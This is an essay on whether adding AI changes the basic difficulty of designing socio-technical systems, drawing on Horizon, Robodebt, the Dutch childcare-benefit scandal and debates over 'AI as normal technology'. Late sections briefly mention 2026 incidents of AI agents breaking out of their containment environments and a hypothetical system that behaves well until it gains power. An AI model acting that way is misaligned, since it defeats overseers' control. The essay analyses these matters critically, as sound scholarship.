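# Does adding AI change the basic difficulty of designing complex socio-technical systems?

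## What is a socio-technical system, and why is one hard to design?

A socio-technical system is one that needs technical artefacts, people and social rules in order to work. Civil aviation is the usual example. Aircraft, runways and radar can't transport anyone without pilots, controllers and mechanics, who in turn rely on licences, traffic rules, insurance and paperwork. Hospitals, tax offices, payment networks, railways and power grids are also socio-technical systems. Engineers design some parts of these systems, lawyers and managers design others, and some of what holds the parts together developed without anyone designing it.

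Organisations of this kind now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, sort claims and do office work. Some engineers and philosophers see AI as one more complicated machine to fit into arrangements that were always hard to get right. Others think it brings a difficulty that the older methods cannot handle. To settle this disagreement, we first need to know how hard these systems were to design before AI, and why.

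### Artefacts, people and rules

Where does a system stop and its surroundings begin? Systems engineers long gave wavering answers, sometimes counting laws and politics as part of a system and sometimes as its context. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, proposed a rule: count as part of the system anything that it needs in order to perform its intended function and that someone can design. (One of the four authors, Ibo van de Poel, later added further building blocks to make room for AI.)

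Three of their examples show how the rule works. The tyre on an aircraft's landing gear does its job without anyone operating it. An airplane needs a pilot, so the engineer has to design it so that a pilot can fly it. Civil aviation needs pilots and also what Kroes and colleagues call institutions, such as training programmes, licensing, banks, insurers and air law. The word "institutions" refers mainly to the formal and informal rules that enable and limit what people do together, though in everyday speech it also covers the organisations that form around those rules.

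If we studied only the hardware of civil aviation and left out the people and the rules, it would be hard to name a technical relation that makes a baggage belt, a runway and a booking system parts of a single system. The authors also drew up a grid that sorts systems by whether they need people working inside them and whether they need institutions. A tyre, an airplane and civil aviation filled three of the four cells. The authors put a question mark in the fourth, which was for a system with institutions and nobody working in it.

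People can be operators of such a system, users of it, or both. An operator performs a function inside the system, as a pilot or a check-in clerk does. A user is someone the system serves, such as a passenger. A simple way to tell them apart is to imagine automating the person's role. It makes sense to replace a pilot with an autopilot, but not to replace a passenger with a machine. Someone who drives her own car to work is both an operator and a user.

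Unlike a component such as a tyre, operators also change the system while they run it. In traditional engineering, the designer stands outside the thing designed and fixes its function in advance. In civil aviation, many parties keep altering procedures from within, each with its own view of what the system is for, and none can impose its view on the rest. Kroes and colleagues ask what the function of an airport is but offer no answer. They admit that this is awkward for their own definition, which needs an intended function to draw the system's boundary. They conclude that "total design control" over such a system is a doubtful idea.

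### Designing a role, hiring a person

An engineer who needs a pump can specify the flow rate, have a factory make the pump, and send it back if it falls short. She cannot order an air-traffic controller this way. She can only design the role, by writing instructions for it, and the system's owner then finds someone to fill it.

Maarten Franssen, one of the Delft philosophers behind the 2004 definition, has made this central to his account. In *Sociotechnische systemen als hybride systemen*, a lecture to Dutch engineers, Franssen (2015) pointed out that the design of such systems is incomplete, with gaps for people to fill. Training helps people fit their roles, but not completely. KIVI, the Dutch engineering society that hosted the lecture, wrote in its announcement that people never coincide with their roles and usually hold several at once. The controller may also be a parent, a union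 member and a man worried about his mortgage, and this partly shapes how he sees his instructions.

That is a nuisance for anyone whose work depends on control, but designers rely on it. Franssen quotes a passage from a systems-engineering handbook in which C. M. Mitchell and D. W. Roberts complain that designers often think about operators only after buying the hardware and specifying the software. The operators are then left with whatever the machines cannot do, and must also keep everything running in conditions that nobody foresaw. Franssen concludes that the operator's task includes rescuing the system when its design falls short.

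So the design depends on behavior that the specification leaves out. A controller who did only what his instructions required would fully meet the specification but make the airport more dangerous.

### When nobody agrees on the problem

Textbooks describe engineering design as a series of translations. Engineers turn a client's need into functional requirements, which state as exactly as possible what the device must do. They then turn the requirements into specifications for the parts and, usually after some going back and forth, produce a blueprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* says this picture is most idealised at the very start, because many design tasks begin with a situation that people find unsatisfactory without being able to say what would satisfy them.

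In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) called such problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" problems, like those in chess or mathematics, where everybody can tell whether a proposed solution works. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no point where the work is clearly finished, and its solutions can be better or worse but not true or false. Rittel and Webber traced this to disagreement about values, arguing that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so calling a policy optimal makes little sense without heavy qualification.

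Franssen and Kroes observe in *Sociotechnical Systems* that infrastructure such as a road network or an electricity grid has a large, diffuse group of users who take part for quite different purposes. A hammer, by contrast, has one user at a time, usually with a clear purpose.

There is a formal obstacle to resolving the disagreement by listing everybody's criteria and computing the best compromise. Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and three criteria.

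- On cost, A beats B and B beats C.
- On safety, B beats C and C beats A.
- On speed, C beats A and A beats B.

An engineer comparing three designs on three criteria may find that A is better than B on two of them, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. Counting criteria therefore doesn't identify a best design. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, and Franssen has argued that the same result applies to combining rankings from design criteria. Later work extended the result to some cases with quantitative scores. If this is right, then for most problems with several criteria nobody can rigorously define the "optimal" design, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes.

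A proposal that does worse than the alternatives on every count is still a bad one. Many tasks within a large system, such as working out how thick a runway must be, are tame enough. The wickedness lies mostly in deciding what the whole system is for.

### When the parts will not come apart

Engineers handle large systems by dividing the work. One team builds the engine, another the wing, and each needs to know only a little about the other. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, gave the classic account of why this is possible in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called the property that allows it near-decomposability.

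A system is decomposable if its behaviour is just the sum of what its parts do independently. It is nearly decomposable, as the blog post *Complex systems* (2011) explains, if the parts do affect one another but only slightly relative to the workings of the whole. Simon's worked example, which appears in summary in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat in an insulated building with several rooms, each split into cubicles. Write T_i for the temperature of cubicle i, and k_ij for how easily heat passes between cubicles i and j. Then

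dT_i/dt = Σ_j k_ij (T_j − T_i)

Partitions between cubicles in the same room are thin, so k is large, while walls between rooms are thick, so k is small. If k is a hundred times smaller for the walls, temperature differences within a room might fade within the hour, while those between rooms last for days. Someone studying one room this morning can therefore ignore the other rooms, but over a whole week they need to include each room's average temperature, though not the temperatures of individual cubicles.

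These illustrate Simon's two findings: an engineer can treat a part as if it stood alone over a short period, and the rest of the system affects it only through totals and averages over a long one. When both hold, a design office can assign the parts to separate teams. *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)* warns that complex systems that lack this kind of hierarchy might largely escape human understanding, because people would have to trace the interactions of all their elementary parts.

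The heat equation is linear, so half the temperature difference produces half the flow. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later post on the same blog, objects that many systems are non-linear, so a small difference at the start can produce a large one at the end, and a weak link doesn't guarantee a weak effect. The objection applies strongly to social rules, because they are full of thresholds. A benefit claimant is either under the limit or over it, even if only by a pound, and a suspect is either charged or released. A tiny error in one department can push a case across such a threshold and have a large effect in the next department.

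### When working parts add up to an accident

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why disasters keep happening in industries that spend heavily on preventing them. He singled out two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that the people on duty cannot readily make out. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely, and the process runs so fast, that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought a system with both properties will have serious accidents now and then whatever its managers do, because the remedies conflict. People on the spot need the freedom to use their judgement to handle complexity, but tight coupling requires them to follow drilled responses under central command, and an organisation cannot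 easily have both.

The accidents Perrow described typically start with small failures that combine. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew attention to accidents in which every component did what its specification required. Making each part more reliable does not prevent accidents caused by how reliable parts combine. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of commands and feedback, which engineers call the control structure, and she built a method of hazard analysis on that idea.

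The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany comes close to a pure case. Airliners carry a device that exchanges signals with the same device on nearby aircraft, so that one crew receives the instruction to climb and the other to descend. The devices did this at Überlingen, but the controller on the ground ordered one crew to descend while their device was instructing them to climb. That crew obeyed the controller, the other crew obeyed their device, and both aircraft descended. Franssen finds that both this collision and a near-collision over Japan the year before happened because an exchange between machines interfered with an exchange between people and machines. Each arrangement is sensible by itself, but there was no rule that everybody knew and followed about which takes precedence.

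### Four difficulties in one accounting system

Horizon was an ordinary accounting program with no AI in it. The British Post Office began installing it in its branches in about September 1999, having bought it from a company that now belongs to Fujitsu. Most of the branches discussed here were businesses that postmasters ran under contract to the Post Office. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the program could show false losses and gains in a branch's accounts. Some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known. Yet for all practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

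The Post Office made postmasters pay for the imaginary losses. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales based on Horizon data, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted and another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. When he reported, about 10,000 people were eligible for redress. Families attribute 13 deaths by suicide to the affair. Williams made no definitive finding on whether the affair caused those deaths, but he considers this a real possibility.

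The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry sat for 226 days and heard 298 witnesses to find out what had happened. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*, using government figures, that about 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026.

Horizon had several uses, which called for very different standards. Postmasters used it to balance their books, the Post Office used it to establish debts under its contracts, and prosecutors used it to prove theft. An occasional false shortfall does little harm in bookkeeping if both sides then look for the mistake together, but in a criminal trial it can send an innocent person to prison. Prosecutors relied on the same figures as postmasters, even though a specification good enough for bookkeeping was far too lax for proving theft.

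The attempt to provide redress showed Rittel and Webber's difficulty even more plainly. Ministers had promised that redress would be "full and fair", but more than five years after postmasters won their case in the High Court, Williams still had to recommend that the government announce what the phrase meant. He proposed defining it as what a civil court would award, at the top end of the range. But he added that decision-makers might depart from the legal principles where fairness required it, so they would still have to decide what was fair.

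Horizon also shows what happens when people separately design parts that depend on each other. It is tolerable for a contract to make postmasters answer for missing money if the accounts are right, and for accounting software to have occasional bugs if nobody treats its output as proof. When the two are combined, a programming error becomes a postmaster's personal debt. The only link between them was a figure on a screen, but once that figure showed a loss, the Post Office could suspend or prosecute the postmaster.

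Some of the effects probably also ran in the other direction, from the prosecutions back to the Post Office's trust in its computer. Williams thinks it very likely that many defendants were charged with both theft and false accounting. Their lawyers would have told them that theft from the Post Office almost inevitably carried the heavier sentence, probably immediate imprisonment, while pleading guilty to false accounting would probably keep them out of prison. He has little doubt that many were advised to plead guilty to the lesser charge. To people inside the Post Office, each such plea could have looked like further confirmation that the money was really missing and the computer was right.

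Of Perrow's two concepts, interactive complexity fits this history better than tight coupling. The bugs were intermittent, and a false shortfall created by the software could look much like a miscount or a colleague's dishonesty, which helps explain why the error was hard to see. Tight coupling is harder to find. Operators of a nuclear plant may have only minutes to act, but the Post Office had well over a decade. Postmasters complained almost as soon as the system was in place, their complaints grew louder over the years, and Members of Parliament took them up. Perrow's concepts therefore don't explain why the error lasted so long.

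Leveson is the better guide here, even though Horizon is not a pure example of her kind of accident, because a component did fail. The software had defects, but on their own they would have produced some wrong ledgers and some complaints. They led to convictions because of the conduct of people who were, in many cases, filling their roles in the usual way. The defence lawyers are the clearest example, since Williams says that most barristers skilled in criminal law would have given the same advice. The postmasters' complaints were feedback that could have stopped the process. In Franssen's terms, the postmasters were operators acting as the safety valve, because they noticed that the system had gone wrong and reported it. But the control structure had no route for their reports to reach anyone able and willing to halt the claims.

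Williams attributes the harm to "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals at the Post Office and Fujitsu as well as by the two organisations. Blaming everything on the system would obscure those individuals' responsibility. Better design would not have made people honest, though it might have made the complaints harder to ignore.

### What does "doesn't fundamentally change things" mean?

In his essay *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, Peter Norvig (2015), then a director of research at Google and co-author of a leading AI textbook, described computers as tools that people fit into social mechanisms they design. He wrote that getting this right is difficult mostly "because the world is complex; adding AI to the mix doesn't fundamentally ...".

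The remark is attractive, and it can mean at least three things.

The claim may be that most of the difficulty in building a hospital or a tax office comes, and will continue to come, from the complexity of the world. That could easily be true without settling much about whether AI changes the basic difficulty. A hospital might lose most of its time and money to familiar problems with staffing and procurement, and still have one problem with its diagnostic software that nobody has a method for solving.

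It may also be the claim that the methods engineers and administrators already have (requirements, testing, audits, training and liability) work about as well for a system that contains AI as for one that does not. Claiming that these methods will suffice would be too strong, since they did not suffice at the Post Office.

Norvig's claim may instead be about assumptions. Every method relies on some, and on this reading all of them still hold once AI is added. For example, an inspector who tests a sample of bolts assumes that the untested bolts resemble the tested ones. While that is true, a customer who wants more certainty can pay for a larger sample, but otherwise another thousand tests reveal nothing about the bolts in the wing. This reading is the most demanding of the three and also the most useful, because someone can check it one assumption at a time. If it is true, the claim about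 methods more or less follows, though the methods may take more resources to apply. The reverse does not follow, because a method can still work when an assumption it hardly used turns out to be false.

### Earlier quarrels about novelty, and a test

People have argued in this way about other technologies. When nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, attracted attention and money, some philosophers set up a field of "nanoethics". Others replied that the field was unnecessary because nanotechnology raised no really new ethical issues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert McGinn among them. They argued, for example, that the worry about consumer goods exposing people to toxic substances at unknown risk was a variation on a familiar problem, or an intensification of it, and that existing moral concepts could deal with it.

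The same entry contains an opposite case. The mechanical ventilator could keep patients breathing even when their brains showed no activity and had no chance of recovering. Doctors and lawyers who had taken breathing as a sign of life could not settle whether such patients were alive by examining them more carefully. They needed another concept, which became "brain death."

The two cases illustrate the distinction that matters for AI. A difficulty is new in degree if it is a larger version of a known one, so that the known remedies still work when people apply them with more effort. It is new in kind if it breaks an assumption those remedies rest on, so that more effort is not enough. New terms do not prove that a difficulty is new in kind. Terms such as "explainability" and "meaningful human control", which came into use in the debates over AI and autonomous weapons, may indicate that an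 existing concept no longer works, or may simply rename an old worry.

Four questions help to tell which it is, and they apply to each alleged novelty in turn.

1. Which assumption does AI break? A critic who cannot name one has at most shown that AI makes things harder.
2. Had systems without AI already broken it? If so, AI did not bring the problem, although it may spread it.
3. Does the old remedy carry over to AI?
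4. If it does not, is there a replacement, and has anyone shown that it works?

The test sorts problems by how new they are and doesn't measure how serious they are. False accounts and prosecutors who trust them too much were not new in 1999.

Answering the second question does not settle the third either. One complaint about AI is that engineers cannot fully specify a system and then build exactly what they specified. But this was already true of systems that include Franssen's human operators, since nobody can build a controller or a postmaster to a specification. Organisations manage the problem by training, licensing and monitoring people, and by dismissing or prosecuting those who fail badly. These remedies depend on facts about people, for instance that someone who passed an examination in March will know roughly the same things in April, and that most people would rather not lose their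 jobs. An AI system might be as hard to specify as a human operator but lack the stable knowledge that makes a licence meaningful, or the concern about losing a job that makes a threat of dismissal effective.

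## What is the argument that AI changes nothing fundamental?

Norvig agrees with the pessimists' main point, that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely and reliably. He adds that the same is true of large, complex systems without AI. The internal combustion engine, for example, has served people well for 150 years, but it has also brought pollution, political trouble over oil and about a million deaths a year. A bad record therefore doesn't count against AI in particular, and critics have to name a problem that AI systems have and other systems lack.

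Set out in steps, the argument runs like this.

1. Nobody can reliably build large, complex systems, with or without AI.
2. If AI brought a difficulty of its own, it would come from adaptability, autonomy or universality.
3. Systems without AI have already gone wrong in the ways that people fear from adaptability and autonomy.
4. Universality, the prospect of a machine clever enough for any task, promises less than people think, because many problems do not yield to cleverness.
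5. So the difficulty comes mostly from the complexity of the world, and designers should concentrate on the arrangements into which they fit their tools.

The argument depends most on its third step, which concerns adaptable programs, meaning those that change as they learn from examples. An adaptable spelling corrector can pick up "bitcoin" without waiting for a new dictionary, but such programs can also make new mistakes that are harder to predict. Norvig replies that tools exist for this, and that AI designers must learn to deal with adaptability as bridge designers learned to deal with crosswinds.

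He also addresses a worry about goals. Some AI systems estimate the state of the world, simulate the results of each possible action and choose the action with the best expected outcome. If their designers describe "best" wrongly, the systems pursue the wrong thing. He answers that people have always made this mistake. The framers of the US Constitution wrote down what they wanted and made what Americans now recognise as an error. A later generation corrected it with the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. He also cites stock markets, whose designers let speculators create bubbles.

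He cites the traffic light as a precedent for autonomy. It replaced police officers who directed traffic, and it makes some errors they would not have made, but people decided the trade-off was worthwhile.

### How much does a precedent prove?

The first step shows that two things are hard, but not that they are equally hard or hard for the same reason. Nobody can reliably predict next month's weather or next month's share prices. Meteorologists have improved their forecasts with better measurements, whereas a trusted forecast of share prices would itself move the prices. Describing both as just difficult forecasting problems would miss why more effort helps with one of them.

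Norvig could fairly reply that he never claimed equality. The first step only puts the burden of proof on the critic, and Norvig then looks for differences himself. But his argument then depends on his precedents, and some support it better than others.

Traffic lights show that people have accepted machines that act without supervision. The public could judge whether to accept them because an engineer can list every state of a set of lights and check that two crossing streams of traffic never get a green light together. A driverless car also acts on its own, but nobody can list its behaviour in that way, so the acceptance of traffic lights does not settle whether people can judge driverless cars equally well.

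The example of crosswinds supports the argument less well than it seems to. In November 1940, a suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State twisted itself apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, four months after it opened. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push and made the bridge strong enough to resist it. They had not considered that a moving deck can draw energy from the wind and swing further and further. Calculating the steady push more carefully would not have revealed the danger. Engineers needed a different method, so they began testing model bridges in wind tunnels. Crosswinds were therefore a new kind of problem, because they broke an assumption behind the old calculations, but engineers still dealt with them. This precedent is encouraging for AI because engineers found the new method they needed. Norvig says that tools for adaptability exist,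 but he does not name any.

The Constitution is an even less reassuring example. It shows that people misdescribed their goals long before computers, but also that a familiar kind of mistake can take almost eighty years and a civil war to correct.

Norvig later showed more concern about goals in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), his textbook with Stuart Russell. They describe the field's standard model as building machines that pursue objectives people give them. They doubt that this model is right in the long run, because it assumes that people can state their objectives completely. On this account, misstated goals are still an old problem, but the proposed solution is to build the machine differently.

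In the essay, Norvig thinks AI may depart from precedent in one way. Earlier technological revolutions changed work over generations, and this one may do it within years. He calls the resulting unemployment and inequality the most serious concern about future AI systems, and expects that society will need new conventions and safety nets. Earlier societies also relied on this kind of remedy, but they had decades for it to work.

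### Disasters with familiar causes

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make this case from the history of accidents in *Unsafe at any AUC*, using systems safety, the engineering tradition to which Nancy Leveson belongs. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells, say, sick patients from healthy ones. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. Carmakers used to blame crashes on drivers and roads, and Nader held them responsible for the car itself. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they look for safety in a model's scores and neglect the organisation that uses it. They conclude that real AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment".

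Proponents of this argument cite disasters in which different technologies failed for similar organisational reasons. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a few engineers had warned repeatedly that launching in cold weather raised the risk of failure. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the underlying habit, in which people come to accept a degraded condition because nothing terrible has happened yet. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, ran on ordinary software. Its makers were so confident in the design that operators and regulators discounted reports of incidents.

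The Boeing 737 MAX is the case most directly relevant to AI. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a related system's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of safety. But the MAX version differed in important ways, notably by acting on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Regulators then grounded the fleet for more than a year. Boeing had treated success in one setting as proof of safety in another, as a developer does when offering a benchmark score as proof that a model is safe to use in a clinic.

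AI systems have failed in the same way, for reasons that had nothing to do with the sophistication of the technology. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this. Ranking the patients by cost in a spreadsheet would have produced the same error.

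Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had made a similar argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), after examining real failures of deployed AI. The technical vocabulary of AI safety research described part of what had gone wrong, but they had to consider the people and organisations around the software to explain the rest. Kroll and colleagues cite them for the claim that safety is as much a social and organisational matter in AI as in older systems, whatever the components.

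Learned components can behave strangely, but Kroll and colleagues argue that engineers have met strange behaviour before. During preparations for a space shuttle mission in 2008, a crack turned a diode, which lets current through in one direction, into a capacitor, which stores charge. The control modules then read the same sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues take such surprises as evidence that engineers understand a system poorly, not that it is a new kind of thing.

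They also think that the belief in AI's novelty is itself harmful. Because developers assumed that machine learning was a unique form of software engineering, many gave up requirements engineering, the practice of stating in advance what a system must do and why. If this is right, older methods seem not to work for AI partly because people stopped applying them.

Kroll and colleagues offer a counterexample from the technology industry. Large internet platforms change constantly and are too complex for anyone to understand fully, yet they rarely go down. Site reliability engineering keeps them running, and its main tool is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it allows about 43 minutes of failures over 30 days. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company delays new features until it is stable again. Managers can override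 this rule, but they agreed to it in advance, and overriding it has a downside for them. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation can manage a complex and ever-changing system if its leaders commit themselves to doing so.

The example supports them only where failures are easy to count. People notice within seconds when a website goes down, but if a public agency wrongly denies a benefit, the decision looks the same as a correct one until somebody contests it. The agency can't keep a budget for errors that go unrecorded.

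### Two welfare scandals

Two government programmes that ended in national scandals provide a rough test of the idea that the organisation matters more than the type of software. Australia used a fixed arithmetic rule to recover welfare payments. The Netherlands looked for errors in childcare benefit claims using methods that included a model trained on past cases.

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. Its software compared the income people reported to the welfare agency with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and then claim benefit for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. If she did not supply payslips, the software would spread her 26,000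 dollars across the year, assign her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and turn her benefit into a debt.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, who approved a settlement in 2021. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

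The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and reclaimed it when officials found something wrong. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications to score new ones for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials examining a case received no explanation for its high score. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government has since recognised tens of thousands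 of parents as victims and set a minimum payment of €30,000 for each.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Task of the software | It calculated the debt. | It helped to choose whom officials would check. |
| Legal basis | The law assessed income fortnight by fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit it. | Officials and judges read the statute as requiring repayment of the whole benefit even for small faults. |
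| Burden of proof | Recipients had to find payslips that were often years old. | Parents had to prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. |
| Appeal | Tribunal members rejected such debts from 2017. The department did not appeal, and it did not stop. | The highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019. |
| Typical error | The rule invented income for people whose earnings were uneven. | The model cast suspicion on people for reasons that neither they nor the officials could examine. |

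Both governments asked citizens to disprove a debt with documents that many no longer had, and in both countries the appeal system failed to stop the practice for years. The Post Office treated its postmasters in much the same way, relying on an accounting program. Evidently, a state can do this to people without machine learning. Ordinary safeguards, such as checking that the law permits the method and requiring the agency to prove its claim, would have protected people in both countries, so Kroll and colleagues have a good case here.

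But the two cases differ on the most important point, which is what produced the debts. In Australia the averaging rule produced the false debts, whereas in the Netherlands the model only helped decide whom officials looked at. The ruinous sums there came from a human choice to read the statute as all-or-nothing, and that reading also ruined parents whom officials had picked out by other means. Most of the Dutch disaster would have happened without the model. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about what happens when a learned component itself decides who owes what.

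It does contain a hint of a difference. A lawyer rejected the averaging rule from a written description before the scheme began. An investigator who had the list of inputs could also see that the model used nationality. If the tax administration had left nationality out, the model might still have used other details correlated with it, and no list of inputs would have revealed that.

### The trouble with learning from accidents

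Someone who studies only disasters will find ignored warnings in nearly all of them. To know whether ignored warnings cause disasters, one would also need to know how often managers overruled engineers' warnings and nothing happened. This problem affects every case Kroll and colleagues use. It also affects the comparison of Robodebt with the Dutch scandal, since both are famous because they went wrong. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that, although an accident proves a system was unsafe, the absence of accidents does not prove it was safe.

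Investigators also had years to study the shuttle, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, which stayed the same while they worked. AI developers release new models every few months, so the sample consists mostly of failures in systems less capable than the current ones. Those failures may be weak evidence about failures that only more capable systems can have.

The best reply is that systems safety researchers study accidents to find their mechanisms, not to estimate how often accidents happen. When they find a mechanism, such as bad news failing to reach senior managers, they look for it elsewhere. A mechanism that depends on deadline pressure and career concerns should work in an AI company as it did at NASA.

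The reply is sound, but it covers only the mechanisms seen in past accidents. Kroll and colleagues seem to recognize this gap. They recommend Leveson's method of hazard analysis for AI, but list as an open question whether the method needs changes, because developers specify much of an AI system through examples rather than written procedures. That is a large question to leave open in a paper that argues AI can be assessed.

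### Control from the outside

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument less on past accidents and more on methods of control. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires no technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor.

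Narayanan and Kapoor think most discussions of control dwell on two extremes. One is to rely on alignment alone, which means training a model to behave as people intend. The other is to have a person approve every action, which is so slow that people either approve without checking or lose out to less careful competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods between these extremes. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a harmless state. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure passes a limit, as do the trading curbs introduced after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, gives each person or program only the access its task requires.

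Several of these methods work even if nobody can predict what the component will do. For example, an AI assistant that can draft a refund but has no access to the bank account cannot pay the wrong customer, however badly it reasons. This is the best argument for the view that AI leaves the basic difficulty unchanged, because if it is right, AI can be unpredictable without making design much harder.

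The argument's reach depends on how much access an organisation withholds from its AI. The assistant is safe because it cannot pay anyone, so somebody else still has to make the payments. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the temptation to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they expect companies to hold back because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They cite driverless cars, where Waymo was the most cautious of four companies and did best, while Cruise and Uber dropped out. They acknowledge that social media went the other way. Its recommendation algorithms have been blamed for many social ills, but researchers still dispute what the algorithms caused, so companies had little to fear. Welfare decisions look more like social media in this respect. A car crash is obvious at once, whereas Australia took years to stop a welfare scheme that had wronged several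 hundred thousand people. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Does slow adoption make AI a tool?

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to build products, change their routines and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much effect. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel supports this part of their argument in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), writing that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

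According to a critic's Substack post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make two inferences that don't follow. They conclude that AI continues the line of past technologies because its effects arrive gradually, and that it is normal because it continues that line. But something can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it, and the pace of its spread doesn't show whether it is a tool.

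Narayanan and Kapoor had in effect answered this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They make two largely separate arguments there, so a reader can accept either and reject the other. Their economic argument rests on slow adoption, and their safety argument rests on control without alignment, which they call possible and not even "particularly hard". The guide predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them.

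The separation is less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their original essay also relies on slow adoption as a safeguard against an AI system that takes its instructions too literally. They argue that organisations would not let a system make important decisions before it had proved reliable in minor ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would not be given more responsibility. This assumes that good behaviour in minor decisions predicts good behaviour in important ones. Boeing made the same assumption when it cited its tanker's record. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider a system that behaves well only until it has gained enough power, and they regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve.

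Narayanan and Kapoor use the failure of a sepsis prediction tool to explain why hospitals and agencies adopt complex models slowly, but the case is also evidence against slow adoption, because hospitals were already using the tool. The company Epic sold it to them to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. The data it had learned from included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis.

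The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument but doubts the one about risk. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his article, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), as arguing that AI is not normal, because AI systems develop abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and that governments may therefore have to keep some products off the market. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt anything. Safety from misuse then depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from a new capability. They would rather have governments strengthen defences than restrict models, partly because rivals can match the leading models within months. This policy argument may well be right, but it no longer relies on slow adoption to limit the risk.

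*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how the word "normal" can apply when the essay itself describes hypothetical systems that can think much as people do. The *Guide* replies that the claim is only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, which is deliberately weak and almost a tautology to those who share it. Such a weak claim is easy to defend, but a hospital cannot use it to determine whether its methods for checking an infusion pump will also work for a diagnostic model.

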